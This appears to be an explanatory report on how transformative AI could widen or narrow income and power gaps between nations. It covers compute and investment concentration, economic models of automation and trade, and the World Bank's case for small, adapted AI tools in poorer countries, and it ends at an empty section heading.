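# How transformative AI could widen inequality of wealth and power between nations, and what cooperation could do about it

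## What leading and lagging nations are, and how wide the gap is in 2026

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually because it can do most human work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all, or nearly all, the work people can do. The terms overlap, but only transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy. A country could have access to AGI and change little for years if it lacked the electricity, machinery or institutions to use it. AI that falls well short of AGI could still transform an economy if it took over enough of the tasks that limit production.

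Economists, development agencies and security analysts disagree about how transformative AI would affect gaps in income and power between countries. The question arises because so few countries make the technology. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report is the panel's first assessment since the General Assembly set it up in 2025. The United Nations (2026) announced in July that the panel's 40 members serve independently of any government or company.

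Leading nations are the countries that build the most capable AI and hold most of the computing power for it, chiefly the United States and China. Lagging nations mainly use AI that others have built. The terms describe a country's position in AI rather than its wealth. Japan is rich but lags, and China leads even though its income per person is a fraction of America's.

Much of the argument depends on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from data, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Many leading developers keep their weights private, so customers abroad send each request to servers that the developer controls, and the developer can cut off their access.

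The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so others can download, run and adapt it. The United Nations panel sees an advantage for national control, because the producer cannot revoke access and sensitive data can stay in the country. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards against misuse. A government can download such a model for free but still needs compute to run it.

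### Rich laggards and poor ones

Germany, Japan and France were once among the leaders in high-performance computing, but by May 2025 they played marginal roles in AI computing, according to *AI supercomputers performance share by country* from the research group Epoch AI. Such countries have reliable power, good universities and firms that can pay for the best models. But their companies and ministries depend on models, and often on cloud servers, that foreign firms own, and much of the profit goes abroad. The United Nations panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

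Low-income countries have more basic problems. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), and nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries to have done so. Cheap or free access to a good model removes only one of the obstacles these countries face.

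Most people live in countries between these extremes. The World Bank counts 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, a group that includes India, which has large software and outsourcing industries, as well as countries with hardly any formal office jobs. So a remedy that suits one lagging nation may do little for another. A new data centre might give France more control over AI that its firms already use, while Niger might benefit more from spending the same money on power lines.

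### The income gap before AI

By rough estimate, Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The older ratio is a reconstruction and could be fairly inaccurate, since nobody kept national accounts in West Africa in 1800, but the gap has certainly widened. Britain industrialised first, followed by much of western Europe and North America, and later Japan. Incomes there rose for generations, while incomes in most of the rest of the world rose slowly or hardly at all. Economic historians call this the Great Divergence. In general, divergence means a widening of income gaps between countries, and convergence means a narrowing.

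Catch-up growth can reverse a divergence. It occurs when a poorer country grows faster than a richer one because it adopts technology that others have already developed. Its firms can buy or copy a machine that took decades to invent, and each new machine tends to add more to output where machines are scarce. Catch-up growth is not automatic, however. A country needs people who can run the machines, money to buy them and a government that does not obstruct adoption, and many poor countries fell further behind for much of the twentieth century.

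Catch-up growth has strengthened since the late 1980s and has produced absolute convergence between nations since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*. Absolute convergence means that poorer countries have grown faster than richer ones on average, without adjusting for differences in schooling or institutions. Some poorer countries can still stagnate while the average rises. *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) (Schellekens, 2025), calls the recent period a Great Convergence "that was only great for some". Income per person in the richest country in Asia and the Pacific is still about 200 times that in the region's poorest, the widest range of any region. Both sources warn that AI may undo this progress, but they are not independent, because the Center's post belongs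 to a UNDP project.

Whether a gap is narrowing also depends on how one measures it. If a rich country has an income of $50,000 per person and a poor one has $2,000, the ratio between them is 25 to 1 and the absolute gap is $48,000. If income per person then grows by 5% a year in the poor country and 2% in the rich one, after ten years it will be about $3,260 and $60,950 respectively. The ratio will have fallen below 19 to 1, which is convergence in the usual sense, but the absolute gap will have grown to about $57,700.

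The absolute gap widens at first because 2% of $50,000 is $1,000, while 5% of $2,000 is only $100. At these rates it would keep widening for about 79 years, until the rich country was only two and a half times as rich as the poor one. The poor country would catch up after about 111 years. Two people can therefore both be right about the same decade if one says the gap narrowed as a ratio and the other says it widened in dollars.

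Economists who write about convergence usually measure the gap as a ratio. For power, absolute amounts matter more, and national totals matter more than averages per person, because a country buys data centres, laboratories and weapons with its total resources. China has more than ten times as many people as Japan, so it can outspend Japan on all of these even though the average Japanese person is richer.

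### Who holds the compute

The United Nations panel names computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI. Its figures for compute are stark. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, public and private. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. (A cluster is a large group of chips that work together on the same job.)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American and Chinese shares, but it rests on a database that covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Companies disclose unevenly, so the clusters that Epoch AI could find are not a random sample. On the database's page, *GPU Clusters*, its researchers wrote that they believed the overall distribution was still broadly representative. They also warned that country shares might change dramatically,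 and they have since retired the database.

The figures are also old for such a fast-growing industry. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace has held, more than four-fifths of the capacity in December 2026 was added after Epoch AI's May 2025 snapshot. The shares could have risen or fallen considerably since then.

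Capital expenditure by five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) is projected to rise from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026. The United Nations panel estimates that this is around three times what the rest of the world spends, which is consistent with an American share of about 75%. But the panel's estimate also draws on data from Epoch AI, so it is not a fully independent check on that share.

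A cluster's users can also be in another country. A bank in Brazil can rent chips in Virginia through a cloud service, and the shares by country would count that work as American compute. But the cluster's location determines whose law applies, so the host government can tax the chips, regulate them or order their owner to stop serving a foreign customer.

### Models and the chips behind them

The United States produced about 1.7 notable AI models for each Chinese one in 2025, according to counts by both the United Nations panel and Stanford HAI. The panel counts 59 models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Stanford counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Stanford's totals are probably lower because it used a February 2026 copy of Epoch AI's model database, and Epoch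 AI keeps adding models to the database.

Epoch AI's staff use their judgement to pick "notable" models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or drew many citations. Stanford HAI cautions that the resulting list is not complete. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries. A modest research model counts as much as a flagship that was very expensive to train. The tally also doesn't show who can use the models. Of the 95 in Stanford's data for 2025, developers offered 45 only through a connection to their own servers. The next largest group was open-weight models, which anyone may use and modify.

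A country's share of the inputs can also be a poor guide to how good its models are. In March 2026 the top American model, from Anthropic, led its best Chinese competitor by just 2.7%, as Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports, even though the United States had about five times China's known compute. This narrow lead does not show that the two countries are level. A small difference in test scores can separate a system that finishes a long task from one that fails near the end, and the country with more compute can run more copies of its models. Access also differs. The United Nations panel describes developers that have limited their strongest models for cybersecurity to a select group of organisations.

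The United Nations panel reports that at several steps further down the supply chain for advanced AI chips, one company has 80% or more of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. At each of three other steps, the three largest firms together hold over 60% of the market: the fast memory that sits beside the chips, cloud computing, and the sale of access to large models.

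Stanford HAI credits Nvidia with over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, which is less than its share of the chip market. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Market share indicates how hard it would be for a buyer to switch suppliers this year, but it is a weaker guide to how long a firm's position will last. TSMC's new production in the United States, which began in 2025, is already changing where the chips come from. Two of the three dominant firms are outside both leading nations, and the countries that build notable models need machines from the Netherlands, which builds few such models itself.

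### Money and data centres by income group

Investment is more lopsided than compute. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's index. That is 23 times the $12.4 billion invested in China, a figure Quartz reported from the same index. Stanford HAI cautions against taking this gap literally, because private investment excludes the Chinese state-backed "guidance funds" that also put money into the industry. Public spending on AI is much lower in Europe than in the United States. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, against $20.4 billion in American contracts and grants.

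High-income countries have 17% of the world's people, 86% of its AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital for AI, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). In June 2025 they also had 77% of the capacity in co-location data centres, where customers rent space for their own servers. That is about 16 times as much per person as in the rest of the world. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity, according to a World Bank figure that a journalist cites in People's Daily Overseas Edition's *当鸿沟不断拉大，普惠如何实现？* (2026). The table shows these shares alongside figures on internet access from the Center for Global Development.

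| | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with internet access | 93% | 80% | 52% | 27% |
| Cost of fixed broadband, as a share of average monthly income | 1% | 3% | 8% | 31% |
| Share of the world's data-centre capacity | 77% | 18% | about 5% (by subtraction) | under 0.1% |

Co-location capacity is only a rough measure of AI compute. It includes ordinary servers and leaves out the data centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves, which are disproportionately American. AI compute is therefore likely to be more concentrated than the bottom row shows.

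Income groups also blur the line between leading and lagging nations. The high-income group includes Portugal and Uruguay as well as the United States. China was in the upper-middle group when the World Bank compiled these figures, and it probably accounts for much of that group's 18%. The Bank also reports that high-income countries produce 87% of notable models. That figure must cover an earlier or longer period than 2025, or count models differently, because China produced about a third of that year's models by the United Nations panel's count.

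These statistics measure who makes AI and who owns the equipment, not what people gain from it. A country can import AI as it imports medicines or aircraft, and most of the value of electricity went to people who never built a power station. The statistics are more useful for judging who can set the price of AI, withhold it or collect the profit.

### Where the views part

People who accept all these figures still expect very different futures because they disagree about three questions. One is how long AI will take to reach poorer economies. If those economies are using it productively within a few years, it could help them catch up, as earlier technologies have. If that takes decades, and the leading nations grow unusually fast in the meantime, the ratio of rich to poor nations' incomes could start to rise again.

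It is uncertain whether a lead in AI would last. Britain's industrial lead faded as other countries copied its machines and improved on them. AI might spread in the same way, through open-weight models and imitation. But AI can also help build better AI, so a country that had the best systems first might improve them faster than others could copy them.

More data will not settle what leading nations owe the others. Suppose that AI doubled incomes in Mali and quadrupled them in the United States. Malians would be much better off than before, but further behind Americans. Whether Americans would owe them anything depends partly on whether the gain or the wider gap matters more.

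## The view that AI will widen the income gap between countries

Most of the poor countries that caught up over the past half-century did so by exporting goods their workers could make cheaply. Economists who expect AI to widen the income gap again argue that it will destroy this advantage. If machines can do the same work for less, poor countries' labour loses value, while the countries that own the machines get richer. In the moderate form of the argument, poorer countries gain from AI, but less than rich ones do. In the stronger form, some end up poorer than they are now.

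In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz treat the stronger form as a serious risk rather than a forecast. When a new technology creates winners and losers within one country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. No government can tax winners in California to compensate losers in Dhaka, so a whole country can end up worse off from progress that makes the world richer.

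### Cheap labour as an export

Half a century ago, foreign advisers told South Korea to specialise in growing rice, which it could already do relatively well, but it built factories instead. By exporting simple manufactured goods, East Asian countries gained jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and experience they used to move on to more complex products. Korinek and Stiglitz think this route is closing, partly because the jobs firms can move abroad are often the easiest to automate.

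Many development economists hoped that services would replace manufacturing as the way for poor countries to grow richer. The Center for Global Development cites call centres in the Philippines and IT services in India, and warns that AI reduces the labour these industries need too.

Illustrative figures for a garment exporter show how the loss could happen. Suppose a factory in a poor country makes shirts for a rich one. Excluding cloth, each shirt costs $2.00 delivered: 80 cents for labour, 40 cents for overheads, and 80 cents for shipping and tariffs. A machine in the rich country can make the same shirt for $6.00, and that cost falls by 20% a year.

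| Year | Machine cost per shirt | Wage cut the exporter needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | None |
| 4 | $2.46 | None |
| 5 | $1.97 | 4% |
| 6 | $1.57 | 53% |
| 7 | $1.26 | 93% |
| 8 | $1.01 | Impossible |

For four years nothing seems wrong. By year eight the factory could not compete even if its workers were unpaid, because overheads, shipping and tariffs alone come to $1.20 a shirt. If it bought the same machine, it would still pay 80 cents to deliver each shirt, and most of its workers would lose their jobs anyway.

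If the machine's cost fell by 5% a year instead of 20%, the exporter would keep its advantage for more than two decades, perhaps long enough to move into other products as South Korea did. The Center for Global Development repeats an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 60% of Bangladesh's garment jobs by 2030, but its post cites no study for the figure. Factories there already use AI and robots for some cutting, sewing and inspection, but soft cloth is hard for machines to handle, so the estimate looks high.

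### When exports buy less

A country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, can worsen even if the country keeps all its customers. Suppose the garment factory makes the 53% wage cut in year six and sells as many shirts as before. If imported wheat costs $250 a tonne, buying a tonne used to take the wages from about 310 shirts and now takes the wages from about 670. Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about crowded countries with little farmland that pay for food with factory exports, where a fall like this could push workers below subsistence.

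Their model has a simple production function:

Y = K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is world output, K is capital (including skills), L is unskilled labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The poor country owns only labour, which makes goods for export to richer countries. Automation raises α because capital takes over some of the tasks that workers did. Output rises, which pushes wages up, but labour's share of it falls, which pushes them down.

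A small increase in α lowers wages if K/L is less than e^(1/(1−α)). Suppose there are two units of capital per unit of labour and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output goes up by 7% and wages go down by 11%. The poor country's entire income also falls by 11%, because wages are all it has. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the same change would raise wages by 5%. (The model measures capital and labour in units that make the new technology worth using once K/L exceeds 1.)

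These are short-run results, and Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that the long run can be different. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it until its return falls back to normal. In a model with only capital and labour, and under the usual assumptions about saving, workers end up better off than before.

Workers would lose permanently only if something else, such as land, minerals or skilled labour, were scarce. Its owners might then take more than the total gains, leaving other workers worse off. The stronger form of the argument therefore depends on what would limit growth once machines were plentiful. Even if workers eventually benefit, that could take decades.

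### Robots and capital flows

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Alonso, Berg and colleagues derive a widening income gap from very few assumptions. They compare an advanced country and a developing one that differ fundamentally only in total factor productivity, meaning how much each produces from the same inputs. AI enters the model as an improvement in "robots", a type of capital that substitutes closely for workers. Traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary equipment, complements workers.

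A simplified production function with these features is:

Y = A · K^α · V^(1−α)

V = [L^((σ−1)/σ) + (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is total factor productivity, K is traditional capital, L is the number of workers, Z is the number of robots and b is each robot's productivity. V is the total work that people and robots do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between workers and robots. If robots become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about σ% more robots per worker.

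In this simplified version, firms spend (wb/r)^(σ−1) dollars on robots for each dollar they pay in wages, where w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of a robot. Suppose that a robot and a worker cost the same for the same work in the rich country, and that wages in the poor country are a tenth as high. The table shows the share of firms' spending on labour and robots that would go to robots. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

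| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.01% |

These shares determine how much each country gains when robots improve. If σ is 2, robots that are 10% more productive add about 5% to the total work done in the rich country but only 0.9% in the poor one. If σ is 1, both gain equally, and if it is below 1, the poor country gains more. Alonso and colleagues' result therefore requires their assumption that robots are close substitutes for workers. In their model, the advanced country starts with more robots per worker because it has higher wages and more traditional capital for robots to work with, so it benefits more from each improvement.

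Incomes in the two countries can diverge without wages falling. In the simplified version, with traditional capital fixed, better robots lower wages only if σ is greater than 1/α, which is 3 if traditional capital earns a third of income. With a σ of 2, workers in both countries would gain while the income gap between the countries widened.

In the model, better robots also raise returns to capital most in the advanced country, so if capital can cross borders, it flows "uphill" from poor to rich. Economists usually expect the opposite, because capital is scarce in poor countries and should earn more there. GDP in the developing country then falls for a time. In an extended version where robots replace only unskilled workers, the country with relatively more unskilled workers can suffer a permanent decline in its terms of trade and its GDP.

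If capital flowed from poor countries to rich ones, governments in poor countries would face higher interest rates. A country with public debt of 60% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 1.2% of GDP a year in interest if its borrowing costs rose by two percentage points. For many poor countries, that would mean cuts to schools or clinics.

AI companies have become large borrowers. The biggest cloud companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance rose from under 1% to 10% in two years, according to IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva (2026) in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*. But it is unclear how much this borrowing has raised interest rates in poorer countries. In its October forecasts, the IMF links higher long-term rates to public debt and inflation and warns that these rates can affect financing elsewhere, according to 后 (2026) in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a report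 for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Rates in rich countries therefore matter to poor ones, but nobody has shown that AI is the main reason they are high.

### Profits and tax revenue

Software costs a lot to develop and little to copy, so one company can serve much of the world. A company that already has a lot of data and users is also harder for new rivals to challenge. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to strengthen these advantages until a few "superstar countries" collect most of the profits. They also argue that poorer countries used to find it easier to catch up because governments in rich countries paid for much of the basic research and anyone could use it. Private companies now hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI. Large models differ from most software because every request uses chips and electricity, but the owners of the chips are mostly in the same few countries.

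Suppose a bank in a poor country employs 100 clerks for $500,000 a year and replaces them with a foreign AI service that costs $300,000. The bank saves $200,000, but if the clerks find no other work, national income falls by $300,000, the amount now paid abroad. If they find new jobs that pay more than $300,000 in total, the country comes out ahead. Defenders of automation usually assume that displaced workers will find such jobs, and in past industrial transitions most eventually did.

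The government may lose revenue even if the country as a whole gains. With a 20% tax on wages and a 25% tax on profits, it loses $100,000 in tax on the clerks' wages and recovers $50,000 in tax on the bank's profits. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that labour is traditionally the most heavily taxed part of the economy, so revenue would shrink just when more people needed help. This is probably a bigger problem for middle-income countries than for the poorest, where most people work informally and pay little income tax. But the poorest governments would also have less to spend on anyone who lost work.

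### Unequal preparation

UNDP's work on *The Next Great Divergence* covers health, education and government as well as production. Schellekens distinguishes a capability gap from a vulnerability gap. Countries with good data, skills and infrastructure gain more from AI, and they can also afford to retrain displaced workers. Viet Nam and the Philippines face job losses in vulnerable industries and lack the budgets to cushion them. A country with fewer jobs at risk than Germany could therefore still suffer more from losing them.

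The gains from AI also depend on a country's mix of industries. Schellekens puts productivity gains at 3–5% in finance but less than 1% in agriculture, where many people in poor countries work. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) makes a version of the moderate argument. UNDP estimates that AI could raise annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by around two percentage points, but warns that the gap between countries could widen without strong policies.

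Better preparation may not be enough to close the income gap between countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled the world economy for the IMF, accounting for how exposed each country's industries are to AI, how prepared the country is, and what access it has to data and technology. In the model, AI increases inequality between countries, and they expect differences in growth to persist even if poorer countries improve their preparation and access.

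### What Korinek and Stiglitz would have governments do

Korinek and Stiglitz advise poorer countries to rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing land, natural resources, pollution and monopoly profits. Digital payments could help by making income easier to record, as when a taxi driver's customers book through an app. They also favour public spending that employs many unskilled workers and produces something useful, such as roads, internet networks or care for the elderly. They would consider a universal basic income if labour became redundant, but for now they prefer creating jobs.

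They also want governments to encourage technologies that make workers more useful instead of replacing them. A farming app that advises when to plant and how much fertiliser to use could raise yields without putting farmers out of work. For exports, they suggest replacing the old reliance on factories with a mix of agriculture, services and manufacturing, though they concede AI may also automate the services that are easiest to sell abroad.

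Some of the problem starts in rich countries, where restrictions on immigration keep wages for unskilled work high. This gives companies a strong reason to invent machines that replace unskilled workers. Tax breaks for capital and very low interest rates have a similar effect. Once someone has paid to develop a machine, other firms can often use it cheaply in countries where workers are plentiful. A poor country can influence which machines its own firms adopt, but it has little influence over which ones get invented or which ones its foreign competitors use.

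Korinek and Stiglitz therefore also propose international changes. Governments could divide a multinational's worldwide profits among countries by a formula, so that the company could not report them where taxes are low. Developing countries could set up a joint competition authority, since some technology companies are worth more than a poor country produces in a year. Both proposals would need cooperation from governments that benefit from their own companies' profits.

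### Where the gains of the boom have gone

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) described "a split global economy". Taiwan gained the most, with projected growth of 10.7% in 2026, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of the net trade in computing hardware for AI, while the United States and China account for more than 75% of net imports. Much of the increase in this trade came from higher prices rather than larger volumes, so the terms of trade moved in favour of countries that export chips.

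Poorer countries that import energy and have little to do with the technology industry are in the hardest position. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in the April forecast. But the war in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz and helped push up the average oil price by about 41%. The IMF attributes the split between economies to both the war and AI, so these figures don't measure the effect of AI alone.

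The winners also include developing countries. The IMF expects growth of 8.4% in Vietnam and 5.2% in Malaysia, both of which supply the technology industry, and 7% in India, which relies mainly on domestic demand and services. As a group, emerging and developing economies are still growing faster than advanced ones, at 3.7% against 2.1%. Their lead was larger in 2025, and the IMF expects it to widen again in 2027. These figures measure total growth rather than growth per person, and large economies such as India weigh heavily in them, but they do not yet show a general divergence between rich and poor countries.

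So far, the boom mainly reflects spending on chips and data centres. Georgieva suggests that AI could eventually add about half a percentage point a year to global growth, but the IMF has found only modest effects on productivity in economy-wide data. The boom is therefore little evidence of whether machines will replace garment workers. It could also reverse, and if investors cut spending on AI, Taiwan and South Korea would be among the first to suffer.

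### Physical work, minerals and tourism

Even without robots, AI can replace call-centre workers in Manila, attract investment to American data centres, send profits abroad and reduce tax revenue from office jobs. The garment example depends on machines that can handle cloth. Much of the argument about terms of trade also depends on machines that can do physical work, because most labour-intensive goods require it. Schellekens's data from 2025 suggest that AI will leave manual jobs largely unaffected.

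If AI could do office work but not sew, the terms of trade might even move in favour of garment exporters. Accounting, design and legal advice would become cheaper while shirts did not, so exporters could buy more of these services for each shirt they sold. Georgieva puts the share of jobs exposed to AI at about 60% in advanced economies, compared with 40% worldwide. Exposed jobs include those that AI improves as well as those it replaces, so rich countries would face more disruption but could also gain more. Manual workers might not be protected for long, since AI that can do most engineering would presumably help to build better robots.

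Natural resources could offset some losses. In the extreme case where machines substitute perfectly for workers, Korinek and Stiglitz find that all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. They also say that exporters of rare earth metals may fare very differently from exporters of oil. Georgieva said in October 2026 that AI was raising energy demand and adding to the cost of fuel, fertiliser and food, as reported by Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*. In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz had expected AI to reduce demand for energy and resources overall, but so far the opposite seems to be happening. Higher energy prices help countries that sell energy and hurt the many poor countries that buy it.

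Mines and oil wells also employ few people for the money they earn, and foreign companies own many of them. To replace the wages that a garment industry pays, a government would have to tax the profits and spend the revenue well.

Tourism creates more jobs, and Korinek and Stiglitz note that it has resisted automation fairly well, though it is vulnerable to pandemics. If AI made people in rich countries much richer, they would probably travel more, and some might retire or seek medical treatment abroad. But a country cannot easily become a popular destination. Chile has copper, and Thailand has beaches and hospitals that already attract foreigners. Bangladesh has few minerals, imports much of its fuel and receives few tourists, so it would have far fewer alternatives if sewing were automated.

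## The view that AI will help poorer countries catch up

Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 per million in high-income countries. They are also short of teachers, agronomists and trained officials, and training enough could take generations. People who expect AI to help poorer countries catch up argue that it can supply much of this missing expertise within years and at a price those countries can afford.

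The fullest statement of this view is the *World Development Report 2026*. When the World Bank (2026) released it in August, it said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, thinks poor countries have more to fear from using AI too late than from AI itself, which he calls "a lifeline they should grasp before it slips away". He compares the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when Britain was roughly four times as rich per person as India. By the end of the twentieth century, it was ten times as rich.

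### Expertise without the experts

Unlike steam engines and electric motors, which mainly replaced muscle, AI can do work that needs judgement, such as reading a scan or forecasting rain. The World Bank stresses that people who can do this work are scarce in developing countries. AI can lower the skill a job requires, so more people qualify for it. It can also let a nurse do a task that once required a specialist, or help a teacher prepare better lessons.

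AI could narrow the gap between countries by providing expertise, which is most useful where it is scarcest. A patient in a village with no doctor might get a first medical opinion from AI, which would help more than a second opinion helps a patient in Boston who already has a good doctor.

In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. The Bank hopes that AI will give the farmers and shopkeepers among them the kind of advice that large companies pay for, such as how much stock to order or when to plant. Many of them already use messaging apps, so they could use a chatbot without new equipment.

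### Small AI

A poor country doesn't need to build a very large model to benefit in these ways. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes small AI as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. The *World Development Report* gives five examples.

| Tool | What it does | How it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Identifies crop disease from a photo of a leaf | Small model on a phone, offline |
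| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | Small model on a phone, offline |
| PROMPTS | Answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili | Small model on its own server, by text |
| Rori | Teaches mathematics | Large model in the cloud, by text |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions | Large model in the cloud, by voice call |

The term therefore covers two kinds of tool. Nuru works on a phone with no signal, and no foreign company can switch it off remotely. Students need only a basic phone to use Rori, but it still depends on a large model in someone else's data centre.

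Small models have improved quickly. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, the smallest had 3.8 billion. A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters typically needs 2 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which a phone or laptop can provide. Over the same two years, the price of a given amount of output from a model as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents.

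A small model can outperform a much larger one on a narrow task. For example, one adapted to Nigerian Twitter was better at detecting hate speech there. But small models do worse on complex or open-ended questions and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. Companies may also have little reason to build them, because a tool for people who speak a minor language and have little money may never repay its development costs, even if it would be very useful. The Bank therefore wants governments to provide data and computing power and to buy the tools that work.

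### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank recommends that countries start by adopting AI tools that already exist, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later advance the technology by building leading models of their own. Each step needs more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. Most countries are unlikely to reach the last step soon.

The Bank expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits, because imported tools can fail in ways that are hard to notice. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for identifying patients with suspected COVID-19 was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different.

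Adapting a model costs far less than building one. Latin American developers made Latam-GPT by modifying an open model from the American company Meta. A few developers have gone further, including Sarvam AI in India, which has trained models from scratch, and Lelapa AI, which trained InkubaLM in five African languages. Malaysia took a similar route in semiconductors, assembling and manufacturing chips for decades before a Malaysian company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025.

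Many schools still lack electricity and internet access, so the Bank puts these and basic education ahead of data centres in the poorest countries. This makes its programme slower and more expensive than the phrase "small AI" might suggest.

### How many jobs generative AI could affect

The Bank's optimism also rests on an estimate of how many jobs generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code, could automate or improve. The World Bank gives these figures:

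| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Developing countries have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for each one it threatens, while rich countries have 1.3. This is mostly because poorer countries have fewer clerks and more farmers, and generative AI can draft a letter but cannot harvest maize.

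To produce the estimates, researchers divided 436 occupations into 3,123 tasks and scored how feasible it would be for generative AI to automate each one. They calculated each occupation's average score and how much the scores varied across its tasks. If nearly all the tasks scored high, the World Bank treats the job as one that AI is likely to automate. If the scores were moderate and mixed, it assumes that AI would help with some tasks and leave the rest to the worker. Employment data for 137 countries then gave the share of jobs in each group.

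Inferring effects on jobs from scores for tasks is the weakest part of this method. If AI does half the work of ten clerks, an employer might keep all ten and serve more customers, or might dismiss five, and the scores cannot show which will happen. The Bank describes public school principals as highly exposed to AI, yet it expects AI to relieve them of paperwork rather than replace them. It also acknowledges that the scores involve judgement, describe current tasks and do not measure whether anyone uses AI.

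In the foreword, Gill writes that AI could automate more than a third of jobs in rich countries, over twice the 14.2% in the main text. His figure is close to 32.9%, the sum of the two high-income figures, so he may have counted jobs that AI would improve as jobs it would automate.

Early evidence from job advertisements fits the general pattern. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for the jobs AI could most easily replace fell in high-income countries. The average effect elsewhere was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the data don't represent poorer countries well, and slow adoption could explain the difference just as well as low exposure.

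### What happened in schools and small businesses

One of the most encouraging results comes from a randomised trial of the Rori tutor in Ghana. Students used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at a cost of about $5 per student. According to the World Bank, they gained the equivalent of nearly a year more of mathematics learning than students who did not use it.

A "year of learning" is an inconsistent unit because it depends on how much students normally learn in a year. Researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations, which compare an improvement with the spread of students' scores. Rori's effect was 0.36 standard deviations. A synthesis of trials in five countries, including Ghana, found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions of AI tutoring, which it equated to at least 0.56 years of schooling. By that conversion, Rori's effect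 would equal about 1.7 years of schooling, not one.

A ministry of education should probably expect an effect closer to the average of 0.12 than to Rori's result. The Bank warns that small pilot studies can overstate the effects, so even 0.12 may be too high. Tutoring worked best when teachers supervised it. Students with unrestricted access often used AI to avoid the practice they needed.

A trial in Kenya had a more worrying result. An AI mentor that advised small business owners over WhatsApp helped businesses that were already doing well but harmed those that were struggling. Successful owners asked follow-up questions until the advice suited their business, while struggling owners tended to accept generic suggestions, even inappropriate ones.

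This is a problem for the theory, which assumes that advice is most valuable to people with the least expertise. In Kenya, owners needed some business skill to tell good advice from bad. Better software might solve this by suggesting questions that inexperienced users don't think to ask. Without this, a cheap and widely available chatbot could widen the gaps its designers hoped to narrow.

### What happened in clinics, fields and government offices

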